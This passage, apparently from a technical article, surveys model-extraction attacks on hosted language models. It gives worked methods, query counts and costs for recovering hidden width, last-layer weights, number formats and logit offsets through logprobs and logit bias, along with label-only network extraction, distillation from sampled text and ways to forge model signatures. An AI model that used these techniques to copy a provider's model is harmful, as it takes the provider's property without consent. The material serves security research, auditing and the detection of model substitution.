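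zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Suppose the four-token toy model sits behind an API that returns two logprobs. A bias of 10 on "carrot" raises its logit from −1 to 9, so the API returns "carrot" and "mat", with "carrot" higher by 4. Subtracting the bias from this gap gives −6, the true difference between their logits.

Recovering one full distribution takes v / (k − 1) calls. Finlayson and colleagues put this at 25,000 calls for a vocabulary of 100,000 and a top-5 limit. The example service returns 20 logprobs, so it takes 5,264 calls, as worked out in the first section. Their faster formula uses all k places in the list but loses precision because it subtracts nearly equal numbers, so they use one place for the reference token instead.

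Finding only the width is much cheaper than copying the last layer, because the logits of slightly more than d tokens are enough. For the example service, the minimum numbers of queries are roughly these:

| What the API offers | Width | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Top-20 logprobs and logit bias | 0.9 million | 22 million |
| Top-5 logprobs and logit bias | 4.2 million | 102 million |
| Chosen token and logit bias | 62 million | 1.5 billion |

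The last row uses the 3.7 queries per logit that Carlini and colleagues needed without logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues roughly estimated that the 102 million calls would cost $512 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. At the same price per call, the text-only version would cost about $7,600, which a company could easily afford.

In principle, a token's probability can be recovered even if the API returns only the top logprob and the only bias allowed is −1 on chosen tokens. In the toy model, lowering the logit of "sofa" by 1 raises the probability of "mat" from 84.2% to 90.7%, and the probability of "sofa" can be calculated from that increase. Carlini and colleagues got only about 6 bits of precision this way, compared with 23 from the top-5 method.

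Once someone has d independent full outputs, about 4,096 logits of any further output determine the rest, so getting a new full distribution from the example service takes 216 calls rather than 5,264. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one person could do the preparatory work and share the result. This faster extraction may be the most useful product of the method, since recovering hidden prompts and copying a model can both use many full distributions.

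### What the 2024 extractions found

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of width | Cost of last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

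OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers also extracted the complete last layers of ada and babbage for less than $20 in total. The copies differed from the real weights by less than 0.0007 on average (root mean square), but this was measured using the best possible G, which can't be found without the real weights. The researchers later deleted the data.

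Finlayson and colleagues had no such confirmation for their measurement of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They interpreted this as a width of 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and because errors in the data can only raise the count.

In the toy model, if such an error changes the third output from (2, 0, 2) to (2, 1, 2), the output no longer lies on the plane. The smallest singular value rises from 0 to about 0.5, and the model appears to have a width of 3 instead of 2. In a large model, each corrupted output likewise adds one to the apparent width. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that 504 corrupted outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

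That would be about 8% of their sample, which is plausible. They found that OpenAI's API answered the same query with one of several slightly different distributions, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. A distribution assembled from thousands of calls could therefore mix several versions. To prevent this, they left two tokens unbiased in every call and identified the version from the gap between them. This raised their estimate to 133,000 calls per distribution.

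Going from 4,600 to 4,096 is still a guess, because a model's width need not be a power of two. The width of babbage-002 is 1,536, which is three times 512. If multiples of 512 are allowed, 4,608 would be as natural a width as 4,096, and it falls inside the measured range. The data support an upper limit of about 4,650 better than they support any single number.

Someone repeating the measurement could check for corrupted outputs by testing whether each output is a linear combination of the others. With well over d outputs, sound ones pass this test and corrupted ones usually fail. Removing the outputs that fail and counting again should bring the estimate down to the true width.

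### What works since the APIs changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. They report that Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, and at OpenAI the bias stopped affecting the returned logprobs. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the method never worked on its models.

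In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that works without logit bias. They assume that an API returns only the logprob of each sampled token. Different prompts produce different tokens, so most of the matrix Q stays empty. They therefore search for strange prompts, such as mixtures of scripts, emoji and Braille, that make the model spread its probability over a great many tokens. They sample each prompt repeatedly at a temperature of 2, keep the tokens that appeared after every retained prompt, and look for the bend in the resulting spectrum.

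On 32 open models, the estimated width was wrong by 23% on average. The estimate was exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. Ellis and colleagues also estimated depth (the number of layers) and total parameter count from the delay before the first token, which grows with depth and width. These estimates were off by about 53% for models with more than 3 billion parameters.

The method needs more than 200 billion tokens. Even at ten cents per million, that would cost more than $20,000 and give only an approximate width, whereas recovering the exact width cost $200 in 2024. Removing logit bias therefore protected the width fairly well. It protected the last layer even better, because the 2024 methods fail without logit bias and the method of Ellis and colleagues does not recover the layer. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 survey of attacks on hosted models, still cites the 2024 work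 for recovering a production model's last layer.

Text alone may also reveal a model's approximate size. Ellis and colleagues describe Li's 2026 method of asking a model obscure factual questions and comparing its number of correct answers with the results from open models of known size. The method works because storing more facts takes more parameters, and restricting access to the model's probabilities cannot block it.

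### The number format

Computers store numbers in formats of limited precision, and a model needs fewer computing resources to run in a coarser format. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. BF16 uses 16 bits and can represent only 65,536 different values, which are about 0.008 apart near 1. FP8 formats use 8 bits and are even coarser.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that a single answer with 20 logprobs is usually enough to identify the logits' number format. Each logprob is a logit minus the same constant, w, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If the logits are in BF16, they lie on a coarse grid, and subtracting w moves them off it. They therefore look for a value of w that, when added to the logprobs, puts all 20 back on the grid.

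Finding w doesn't take long, because the first logit must be one of 65,536 values. That leaves at most 65,536 candidates for w, and each further logprob eliminates most of those that remain. *Precision extraction* gives an example in which three of the logprobs are about −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288. Adding w = 3.1374 turns them into 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375, all of which BF16 can represent exactly. A BF16 value has roughly a one in 32 chance of also fitting an FP8 format, so 20 values would almost never all fit one by accident.

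Across 100 prompts per model, the method gave FP32 for gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4, gpt-4-turbo and two Gemini 2.0 models, and BF16 for gpt-4o, gpt-4.1 and their smaller versions. For each model, at least 97% of the prompts gave the same result. The BF16 results are stronger evidence because the method returns FP32 when no coarser format fits. It would therefore also return FP32 if a provider computed logits in BF16 and then rescaled them in FP32. In tests with known formats, the method also misidentified one of the two FP8 formats as the other 11% of the time.

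The method does not use logit bias, so the 2024 changes do not affect it. It needs several logprobs from the same position, so it does not work with APIs that return only the chosen token's logprob. Zhang and colleagues consider the leak minor and say that the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return logprobs. The number format of the logits may differ from that of the weights or the other layers.

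### The offset that probabilities hide

Finding w also recovers the original logits, including the constant shared by all of them, which the softmax removes. This method requires logprobs and a coarse number format. In October 2026, Chen and Gong published a way to find the constant from chosen tokens alone, using the rounding that occurs when a server adds logit bias.

Their example uses the two logit pairs from the first section, (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875), which have identical probabilities. In exact arithmetic, any bias would affect both pairs in the same way. In FP32, however, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so it is 2⁻¹⁹ just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ just above. The user gives the first token a bias of 2 and the second a bias of 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹, which in exact arithmetic puts the second token ahead by 3 × 2⁻²¹.

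| | Logits (30, 28) | Logits (29.875, 27.875) |
|---|---|---|
| First token after bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token, exact | 32 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ | 31.875 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ |
| Distance to next number up | 8 × 2⁻²¹ | 4 × 2⁻²¹ |
| Second token, rounded | 32 | 31.875 + 4 × 2⁻²¹ |
| Token returned | First, if it has priority in a tie | Second |

Above 32, the lead is less than half the distance between representable numbers, so it rounds away. Below 32, it is more than half the distance, so it rounds up. The returned token therefore shows whether the biased logits were above or below 32. By repeating this comparison with other biases, Chen and Gong can find both original logits exactly in at most 52 queries, provided they know the approximate range beforehand. When they had to search two possible ranges, they needed 118.5 calls on average and succeeded in all 384 trials with a small Qwen model on three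 common serving programs.

The researchers ran all of these servers themselves. A commercial service may process its logits differently, and its scores may change with the number of requests it handles at once. In one test, changing the batch size altered 15 of 16 recovered pairs, although the ordinary greedy answers stayed the same. Serving programs can close the channel by subtracting the largest logit before they add the bias.

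Measuring the constant completes the recovery of the last layer. Adding the same vector u to every row of W shifts every logit by u · h and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the 2024 methods cannot determine u from probabilities. Chen and Gong measured the constant for 96 prompts on a tiny model with 512 tokens and a width of 64, and recovered its last layer, including u, up to the usual matrix G. They needed 1.37 million chosen tokens and no probabilities. They used nearly all of those tokens to measure the relative logits and about 1.8% to measure the constants.

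Every choice of u gives the same probabilities, so someone who wants a working copy needs to recover u only if their program uses absolute logits, as some repetition penalties do. The finding is more important as a warning that two APIs with the same documentation can leak different amounts, depending on the order in which they do their arithmetic.

### Why nobody has extracted a whole production model

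The width and last layer are easy to recover because the model's last step is linear. The earlier layers contain nonlinear functions, and the argument about subspaces fails with even one of these. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way around this. Researchers have recovered complete small networks by changing the inputs very slightly and measuring how the output changes, but a language model takes whole tokens as input, and these can't be changed slightly. A language model also has attention and normalisation, returns numbers of limited precision, and is many orders of magnitude larger than those networks.

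Khilar looked one layer further back in a synthetic model, where a nonlinear block turned an eight-dimensional input into internal vectors of width 64. Singular values gave a width of 40 because the block bent the eight-dimensional surface across 40 directions, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that needs two dimensions to lie in. Measuring the surface in small patches gave 7 or 8. The outputs therefore contained evidence of a bottleneck further back, which the standard singular-value method misses.

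The outputs did not reveal the block's weights. Of the 2,048 numbers in its first matrix, 1,792 could change without changing any output, because they acted only on directions that the inputs never used. Khilar concludes that the obstacle is identifiability, meaning that the outputs contain no information about the missing weights.

This explains why an outsider cannot recover the exact weights, but a thief doesn't need them to make a working copy, because weights that never affect an output can take any value. The share of such weights also depends heavily on the design of the toy example, whose inputs used only 8 of 64 directions. The practical obstacle to a working copy is finding any set of weights that reproduces the nonlinear layers, and Khilar's argument doesn't show that this is impossible.

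Another approach is to look for a simpler model with the same behaviour instead of recovering the original weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges logits in a much larger table, with a row for each opening of a text and a column for each combination of continuation and next token. For real language models, this table has approximately low rank. If the rank were exactly low, a simple system that updates its state linearly after each token would reproduce the model, and the paper gives an algorithm for learning that system from logits.

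In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended the guarantee to tables that are only approximately low-rank. They tried a simplified version of their method on a story-writing model with 8 million parameters. The copy wrote mostly grammatical sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

The theory requires the approximation error to fall steeply as the rank increases. In OLMo2-1B, a billion-parameter model, the error fell only as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. The algorithm also requires the full logits after any chosen text. It is the most direct attempt so far to learn a whole language model with a guarantee, but it is far from practical for commercial models.

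### What a rival gains

A model's width roughly indicates its size. Most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, and Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about that many for each token. If it had a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network, its total parameter count could be much larger than its width suggests. The width and number format together could help a rival estimate what the model costs to run.

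The last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model like the example service would hold about 6% of its weights. The layer is useless on its own because it needs internal vectors that the rest of the model computes. A rival could use the stolen layer as the last layer of a student model and train the layers before it, but neither group tested whether this works better than ordinary distillation. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

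These details are therefore of little use to a rival, and a provider deciding whether to offer logprobs has more reason to worry about the full distributions that the same queries produce. The subspace containing a model's outputs may be more useful to customers and auditors than to competitors, because it also identifies the model.

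## Copying a model with and without its probabilities

Most people who want to copy a model don't need its exact weights. They want a model that is as accurate as the original or, more strictly, one that gives the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Suppose a bank's fraud detector and a rival's each classify 90% of transactions correctly. They are equally accurate, but if they err on different transactions, they disagree on 20% of the total. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, note that a model can even be more accurate than the original and still match it poorly.

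A company that wants to sell a competing service needs only a copy that performs as well as the original. A fraudster who wants to work out in private which transactions will get through needs a copy that gives the same answers as the original, though perhaps not in every case. Tramèr and colleagues mention work by Papernot and others in which copies that matched about 80% of a network's answers were good enough to design inputs that fooled the original.

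### Solving for a small model

Logistic regression is a simple yes/no classifier. It multiplies each of d features of a case by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the total into a probability of "yes":

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + β)))

Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β. Every probability the API returns is therefore a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 answers are enough to solve for all of them, provided the inputs are linearly independent once a constant 1 is added to each. Take a model with two features, weights of 2 and −0.5, and a constant of −1, none of which the user knows:

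| Input | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ + β = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + β = −1.5, so w₂ = −0.5 |

Three answers are enough to copy the model completely, however much data its owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues copied a range of such models with 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They also trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service and copied them through the public interface. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits took 650 queries and cost seven cents.

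Rounding the probabilities makes little difference. With two decimal places, the three answers above become 0.27, 0.73 and 0.18, and the user recovers weights of 1.99 and −0.52 and a constant of −0.99. This copy would rarely give a different yes or no from the original. In tests on classifiers with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack using only labels.

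With labels only, the same three queries return "no", "yes" and "no", so the user knows that the answer changes somewhere between (0, 0) and (1, 0). By repeatedly halving that interval, the user can locate the change at 0.5, to within 0.001, with ten more queries. Repeating the search with the second feature set to 1 locates the change at 0.75. The line through those two points separates every "yes" from every "no", so the user can copy all the model's answers with a little over 20 queries. The labels don't reveal the model's probabilities, because weights of 20 and −5 with a constant of −10 would give the same line but probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 on either side of it.

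Lowd and Meek had devised this kind of search earlier. Tramèr and colleagues compared it, and methods that train a copy on the returned labels, with solving the equations:

| Target | Average queries with probabilities | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression with several classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 |

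The comparison for neural networks slightly understates the advantage of having probabilities, since copies made from labels alone agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs, against more than 99.9% for copies made with probabilities. For two-class models, a near-copy could also be made with fewer queries. Training a model, querying the original on the inputs that model classified with the lowest confidence, and training again gave over 99% agreement after 827 queries.

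### Neural networks from labels alone

Those label-only copies of neural networks were approximations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed how to work out the weights themselves from labels alone. The method applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is linear in pieces, and its slope changes only where some unit switches on or off. Earlier attacks relied on detecting these changes directly from the logits.

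An attacker who sees only labels can find the boundary where the answer flips from, say, "dog" to "car". This boundary is made of flat pieces and bends wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker follows the boundary to find these bends. Bends caused by the same unit together reveal that unit's weights, up to an unknown multiple. To find the sign of that multiple, the attacker walks away from a bend in both directions. Units in later layers tend to switch sooner on the side where the target unit is active, so a majority vote over many bends determines the sign. The attacker then moves on to the next layer.

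Carlini and colleagues tested this on a network with 935,370 parameters that classified small photographs. The previous label-only method would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps, while theirs took roughly a day on a 256-core machine. However, they took shortcuts by assuming at each layer that they had recovered the earlier layers perfectly, and by calculating the boundary's direction from the network itself instead of measuring it with queries. The one-day runtime also excludes sorting the bends by unit, which would have taken weeks.

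The attack would take roughly 120 billion queries for this network, which classified 52% of its photographs correctly. The sorting step involved about a million bends, and two flat pieces of boundary meet at each bend. Measuring the direction of one flat piece in 3,072 dimensions takes about 3,000 nearby boundary points, and finding each point by bisection might take 20 queries, so each piece would take about 60,000 queries. A careful attacker could probably manage with fewer, but 120 billion queries would cost $12 million at the price Amazon charged per prediction in 2016.

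Later papers have improved parts of the attack and found limits to it. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that a single unit that is almost always active can block it. Observing such a unit switch between active and inactive gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, so they propose recovering weights across layers instead. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up extraction by several orders of magnitude in tests on fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a small image classifier. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) presents a complete attack.

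None of this applies to language models, for the same reasons that attacks using logits fail on their earlier layers. In particular, following a boundary requires changing the input by tiny amounts, which a user can't do with discrete text tokens.

### What sampling can replace

Someone who sees only text can still estimate a token's probability by repeated sampling, as with "carrot" in the first section. The number of draws needed follows from a short calculation. If a token has probability p, its count in n draws has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other gives the relative error, and setting that to 10% gives

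n = 100 (1 − p) / p

| Probability of the token | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 |
| 0.000001 | 100 million |

The 10% is one standard deviation, so about a third of estimates will be off by more than that. Getting within 10% in 95% of cases takes nearly four times as many draws, or about 384,000 for a probability of 0.001, whereas a single logprob would be enough.

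The 100,000 draws are an obstacle only for someone who needs a particular probability in a particular context. Training a student doesn't require such precise estimates. When a student learns from a soft label, training adjusts each token's logit in proportion to q − p, the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the label is instead one token drawn from the teacher at temperature 1, p becomes 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. Averaged over many draws, the adjustment is the same. It is much noisier at any one position, but a student trains on billions of positions, so the noise largely averages out.

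A top-k list has the opposite problem, because its probabilities are exact but its errors don't average out. Anshumann and colleagues show that keeping only the top k probabilities changes the adjustment from q − p to Sq − p, where S is the sum of the probabilities kept. Training therefore pushes the student towards the inflated probabilities of a rescaled list, such as the 88.1% for "mat" in the cat example, even if nobody rescales it. They also measured the angle between a whole training update and the one that full distributions would give. The angle was 4 degrees with an average of 12 distinct sampled tokens per position, 58 degrees with the top 12 tokens and 30 degrees with the top 300.

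### Students trained on each kind of output

The truncated students described earlier had a higher loss than students with no teacher, but a larger experiment by Anshumann and colleagues shows that a copier gets more from a short list of probabilities than that result suggests. They trained 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens of web text, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher. Besides the loss, they measured the students' average score on a set of tasks and their agreement with the teacher, based on how often the teacher accepted tokens that the student proposed.

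| Labels | Loss | Tokens accepted by teacher | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.37 | 71.1% | 55.6 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 73.0% | 56.6 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 73.1% | 57.1 |
| 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 73.2% | 57.5 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 73.4% | 57.5 |

The student trained on the top 12 has the worst loss in the table, yet it agrees with the teacher nearly as often as the student trained on full distributions, and it does better on the tasks than the student trained without a teacher. Truncation mainly made it overconfident, which raises the loss a lot but doesn't much change which token it ranks first. A provider that looked only at loss would therefore underestimate the risk of exposing top-k logprobs.

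The first row does not exactly match what a copier gets from a text-only API, because people, not the teacher, wrote the web text. The closest test is a smaller one, in which a 300-million-parameter student learned from an average of 2.4 distinct sampled tokens per position. The student got about two thirds of the improvement in loss that full distributions gave, and nearly three quarters of the improvement in agreement. Text from an API gives one sampled token per position, so a student trained on it would presumably do somewhat worse with the same number of positions.

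More training also narrows the gap. When Anshumann and colleagues trained the small student on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, its loss was 2.48 with or without a teacher. The teacher still accepted 65.8% of the distilled student's tokens, compared with 64.6% for the student trained without a teacher. The teacher's probabilities therefore seem to increase the student's resemblance to the teacher more than they improve its performance, as in the image experiments described earlier.

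### The 2026 allegations

The largest known attempts to copy language models have used the text those models produce. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories sought Claude's ordinary outputs, such as code, software tool use and step-by-step reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Those scores can train another model without any logprobs.

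Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much higher figures and named more companies:

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
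| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 in 20 days |

Anthropic also accused a seventh company, SenseTime, of training on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. Some of the exchanges in the table may not have become training data. Anthropic says, for example, that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, while saving at least some of them for training.

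None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June. The Chinese government replied in September, after three US agencies made similar accusations against six companies. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the accusations groundless. The spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused the United States of a double standard.

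Even people who accept that the copying happened disagree about how much it achieved. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the US agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were.

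Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimated that the exchanges reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning sets, and he thought it could meaningfully improve a model. However, he considered DeepSeek's share negligible and doubted that distillation was crucial for any of the three. His main reason was that the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's text can't replace those. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he added that copied text helps most when a laboratory enters a new domain and needs examples to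 start from.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise considers such text a very good starting point but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would set some laboratories back temporarily and hurt the independent ones most.

The public evidence of distillation is thin, as the dispute over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, shows. In July, the Trump administration's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Lambert thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had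 contributed to Kimi K3.

Counts of exchanges don't show how much the copying achieved. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without the copied text, and the laboratories that could do this have not published such a comparison. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic campaigns for export controls and sells the service that the laboratories are accused of copying. Still, a company probably wouldn't collect 151 million exchanges through thousands of fake accounts if the text were of little use. The sceptics' description of the copying as a useful shortcut fits the public evidence better than the agencies' description of it as a "critical core".

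### What withholding probabilities prevents

For a small classifier, returning only labels stops a user from solving for the exact model in a few dozen queries. But at Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, the 26,000 label-only queries in the earlier table would have cost $2.60. The hundredfold increase in queries would protect the owner only if the number of queries were limited or the price were much higher.

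Withholding a language model's logprobs prevents others from cheaply measuring the exact probabilities of unlikely tokens, and it probably makes a student resemble its teacher a little less. It doesn't prevent a rival from training a capable model on the text. Claude's text was enough to attract all the campaigns that Anthropic describes, and their operators tried hardest to get its reasoning. Anthropic now shows users a summary of the reasoning instead, which it says makes the transcripts less useful for training.

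## Identifying a model and detecting changes to it

The scores that help a rival copy a model can also help a customer check which model is answering. Many companies host the same open-weight models, and a host can save money by serving a smaller model, or a quantised one whose weights it has rounded to fewer bits, without telling customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models (an endpoint is one company's address for one model), 11 produced text that did not match the published weights, as Bruckner notes in *One Token Is Enough* (2026).

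### The subspace as a signature

A model's last layer confines its logits to a subspace, and two models almost never share the same subspace. In the toy model, the logit gap between "carrot" and "mat" is twice the gap between "roof" and "mat" for every prompt. If an API returns gaps of 5 and 3, the toy model did not produce them.

For a real model, an auditor takes the last layer from published weights, or collects enough outputs from a trusted API to span the subspace. The auditor then measures the distance from the suspect output to the nearest point in the subspace. A distance larger than rounding error rules the model out. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues tried this on an output from a version of Pythia-70M saved partway through training. The output fitted that version, but not the ones saved just before and after it.

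This test needs at least two more logprobs than the model's width, all from the same position. For the example service, that means at least 4,098 logprobs. A list of 20 would be consistent with almost any model of that width. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call the test impractical because no well-known provider returns full logprobs.

A match is strong evidence of which model a host is running, even if a hidden prompt tells the model to give a false name. But a mismatch doesn't rule out that the host is using someone else's model without permission, because slight fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) may have changed the subspace.

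An auditor with outputs from two dates can also tell roughly what kind of update took place. Finlayson and colleagues suggest these readings:

| Logits for the same prompt | Subspace | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Different | Changed in a few dimensions | LoRA update |
| Different | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

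LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. If it changes the last layer, the subspaces containing the model's logits before and after fine-tuning still overlap heavily. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use this overlap to recognise stolen models. Gemma has a width of 2,048, so after a LoRA update of rank 64, the old and new subspaces together span at most 2,112 dimensions, while those of two unrelated models of that width would span about 4,096. Yang and Wu report that their test still recognised the model after such fine-tuning.

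Quantisation also belongs in the second row of the table. Hosts that quantise a model usually leave its last layer unchanged, so the logits change but the subspace doesn't. A customer who sees this pattern can't tell whether the host has switched to a quantised version of the model or added a new hidden prompt.

### The ellipse signature

Anyone who has mapped a model's subspace can invent new outputs within it, so a match proves little if someone has a reason to fake one. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter check based on the ellipsoid described earlier, which it calls the model's ellipse. The verifier reverses the last layer on an output and tests whether the resulting vector has the length that normalisation gives every internal vector.

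Suppose the toy model normalises its internal vectors to length 2.24, the length of (2, 1). A forger who knows the subspace invents the logits 7, 4.5, 2.5 and −2. These satisfy the rule about the gaps, but they correspond to the internal vector (3, 1), whose length is 3.16, so the verifier rejects them.

Finlayson and colleagues tested outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. They first moved each output into the other models' subspaces, as a forger would. The model that produced the output was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The verifier needs just one output and the model's final layers, but not the prompt or the other weights. The API must reveal at least as many logprobs per position as the model's width.

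The obvious way to forge this signature is to reconstruct the ellipse from the model's outputs. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting the data would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters. Fitting the largest model's ellipse would then take thousands of years on 64 processors, although this estimate is extrapolated from ellipses with at most 256 dimensions.

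Nobody has proved that a forger needs the whole ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues show that, in the worst case, finding even one new point on it takes a number of samples that grows with the square of the width. They leave open whether a fast algorithm could find such a point from those samples. The known difficulty grows only as a power of the width, which is far weaker than the guarantees of cryptography.

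A forger can also save genuine outputs and arrange them so that their top tokens spell out a new text. Every output then passes the check, even though the model never wrote the passage. A provider could guard against this by recording everything the model produces, but that would be expensive.

### The token-ranking signature

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, found a signature that needs only the order of the tokens from most to least likely, not their probabilities. In the toy model, the logit of "roof" is always the average of the logits of "mat" and "carrot", so "roof" always ranks between them. The toy model can therefore produce only 8 of the 24 possible orders of its four tokens. This share shrinks extremely fast as models grow, so a long ranking from one model is almost certainly impossible for any other. A standard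 optimisation program can check whether any internal vector would produce a given ranking.

Short token rankings can't identify a model, because many models can produce them. Finlayson and colleagues needed about the top 370 tokens to tell Pythia-70M from a sister model trained on slightly different data. In a single test on the 8-billion-parameter Olmo 3, they needed the top 2,481 to tell the base model from its chat version. Both numbers are far above the usual API limit of 20 tokens, which DeepSeek also sets, according to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026). But if an API lets users ban tokens, they can get longer rankings by repeatedly banning the returned token and asking the same question again.

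Longer rankings are riskier for the provider because complete rankings reveal an approximate copy of the last layer, even without probabilities. For Pythia-70M, rankings of roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens showed the signature without revealing a good copy of the layer.

The paper proves that constructing a last layer that can produce a given set of rankings is an NP-hard problem, and no efficient general method is known for such problems. In a small experiment, the researchers tried to copy a random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns from its rankings. They usually failed with more than 50 rankings, and when they succeeded with 48, the copy could produce none of 2,000 further rankings from the original.

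The word "unforgeable" in the title is stronger than the proof justifies. The proof covers forged parameters rather than forged outputs, and only in the hardest cases. Nobody knows how hard typical cases are. Small alterations to a genuine output are possible. For any complete ranking that is feasible, meaning that the model can produce it, the number of swaps of adjacent tokens that give another feasible ranking is at least the model's width. Swapping a random adjacent pair in a ranking from the example service therefore has at least a 4% chance of giving another feasible one. Whether anyone can efficiently forge a ranking that supports a useful lie is still an open question, as it is for the ellipse.

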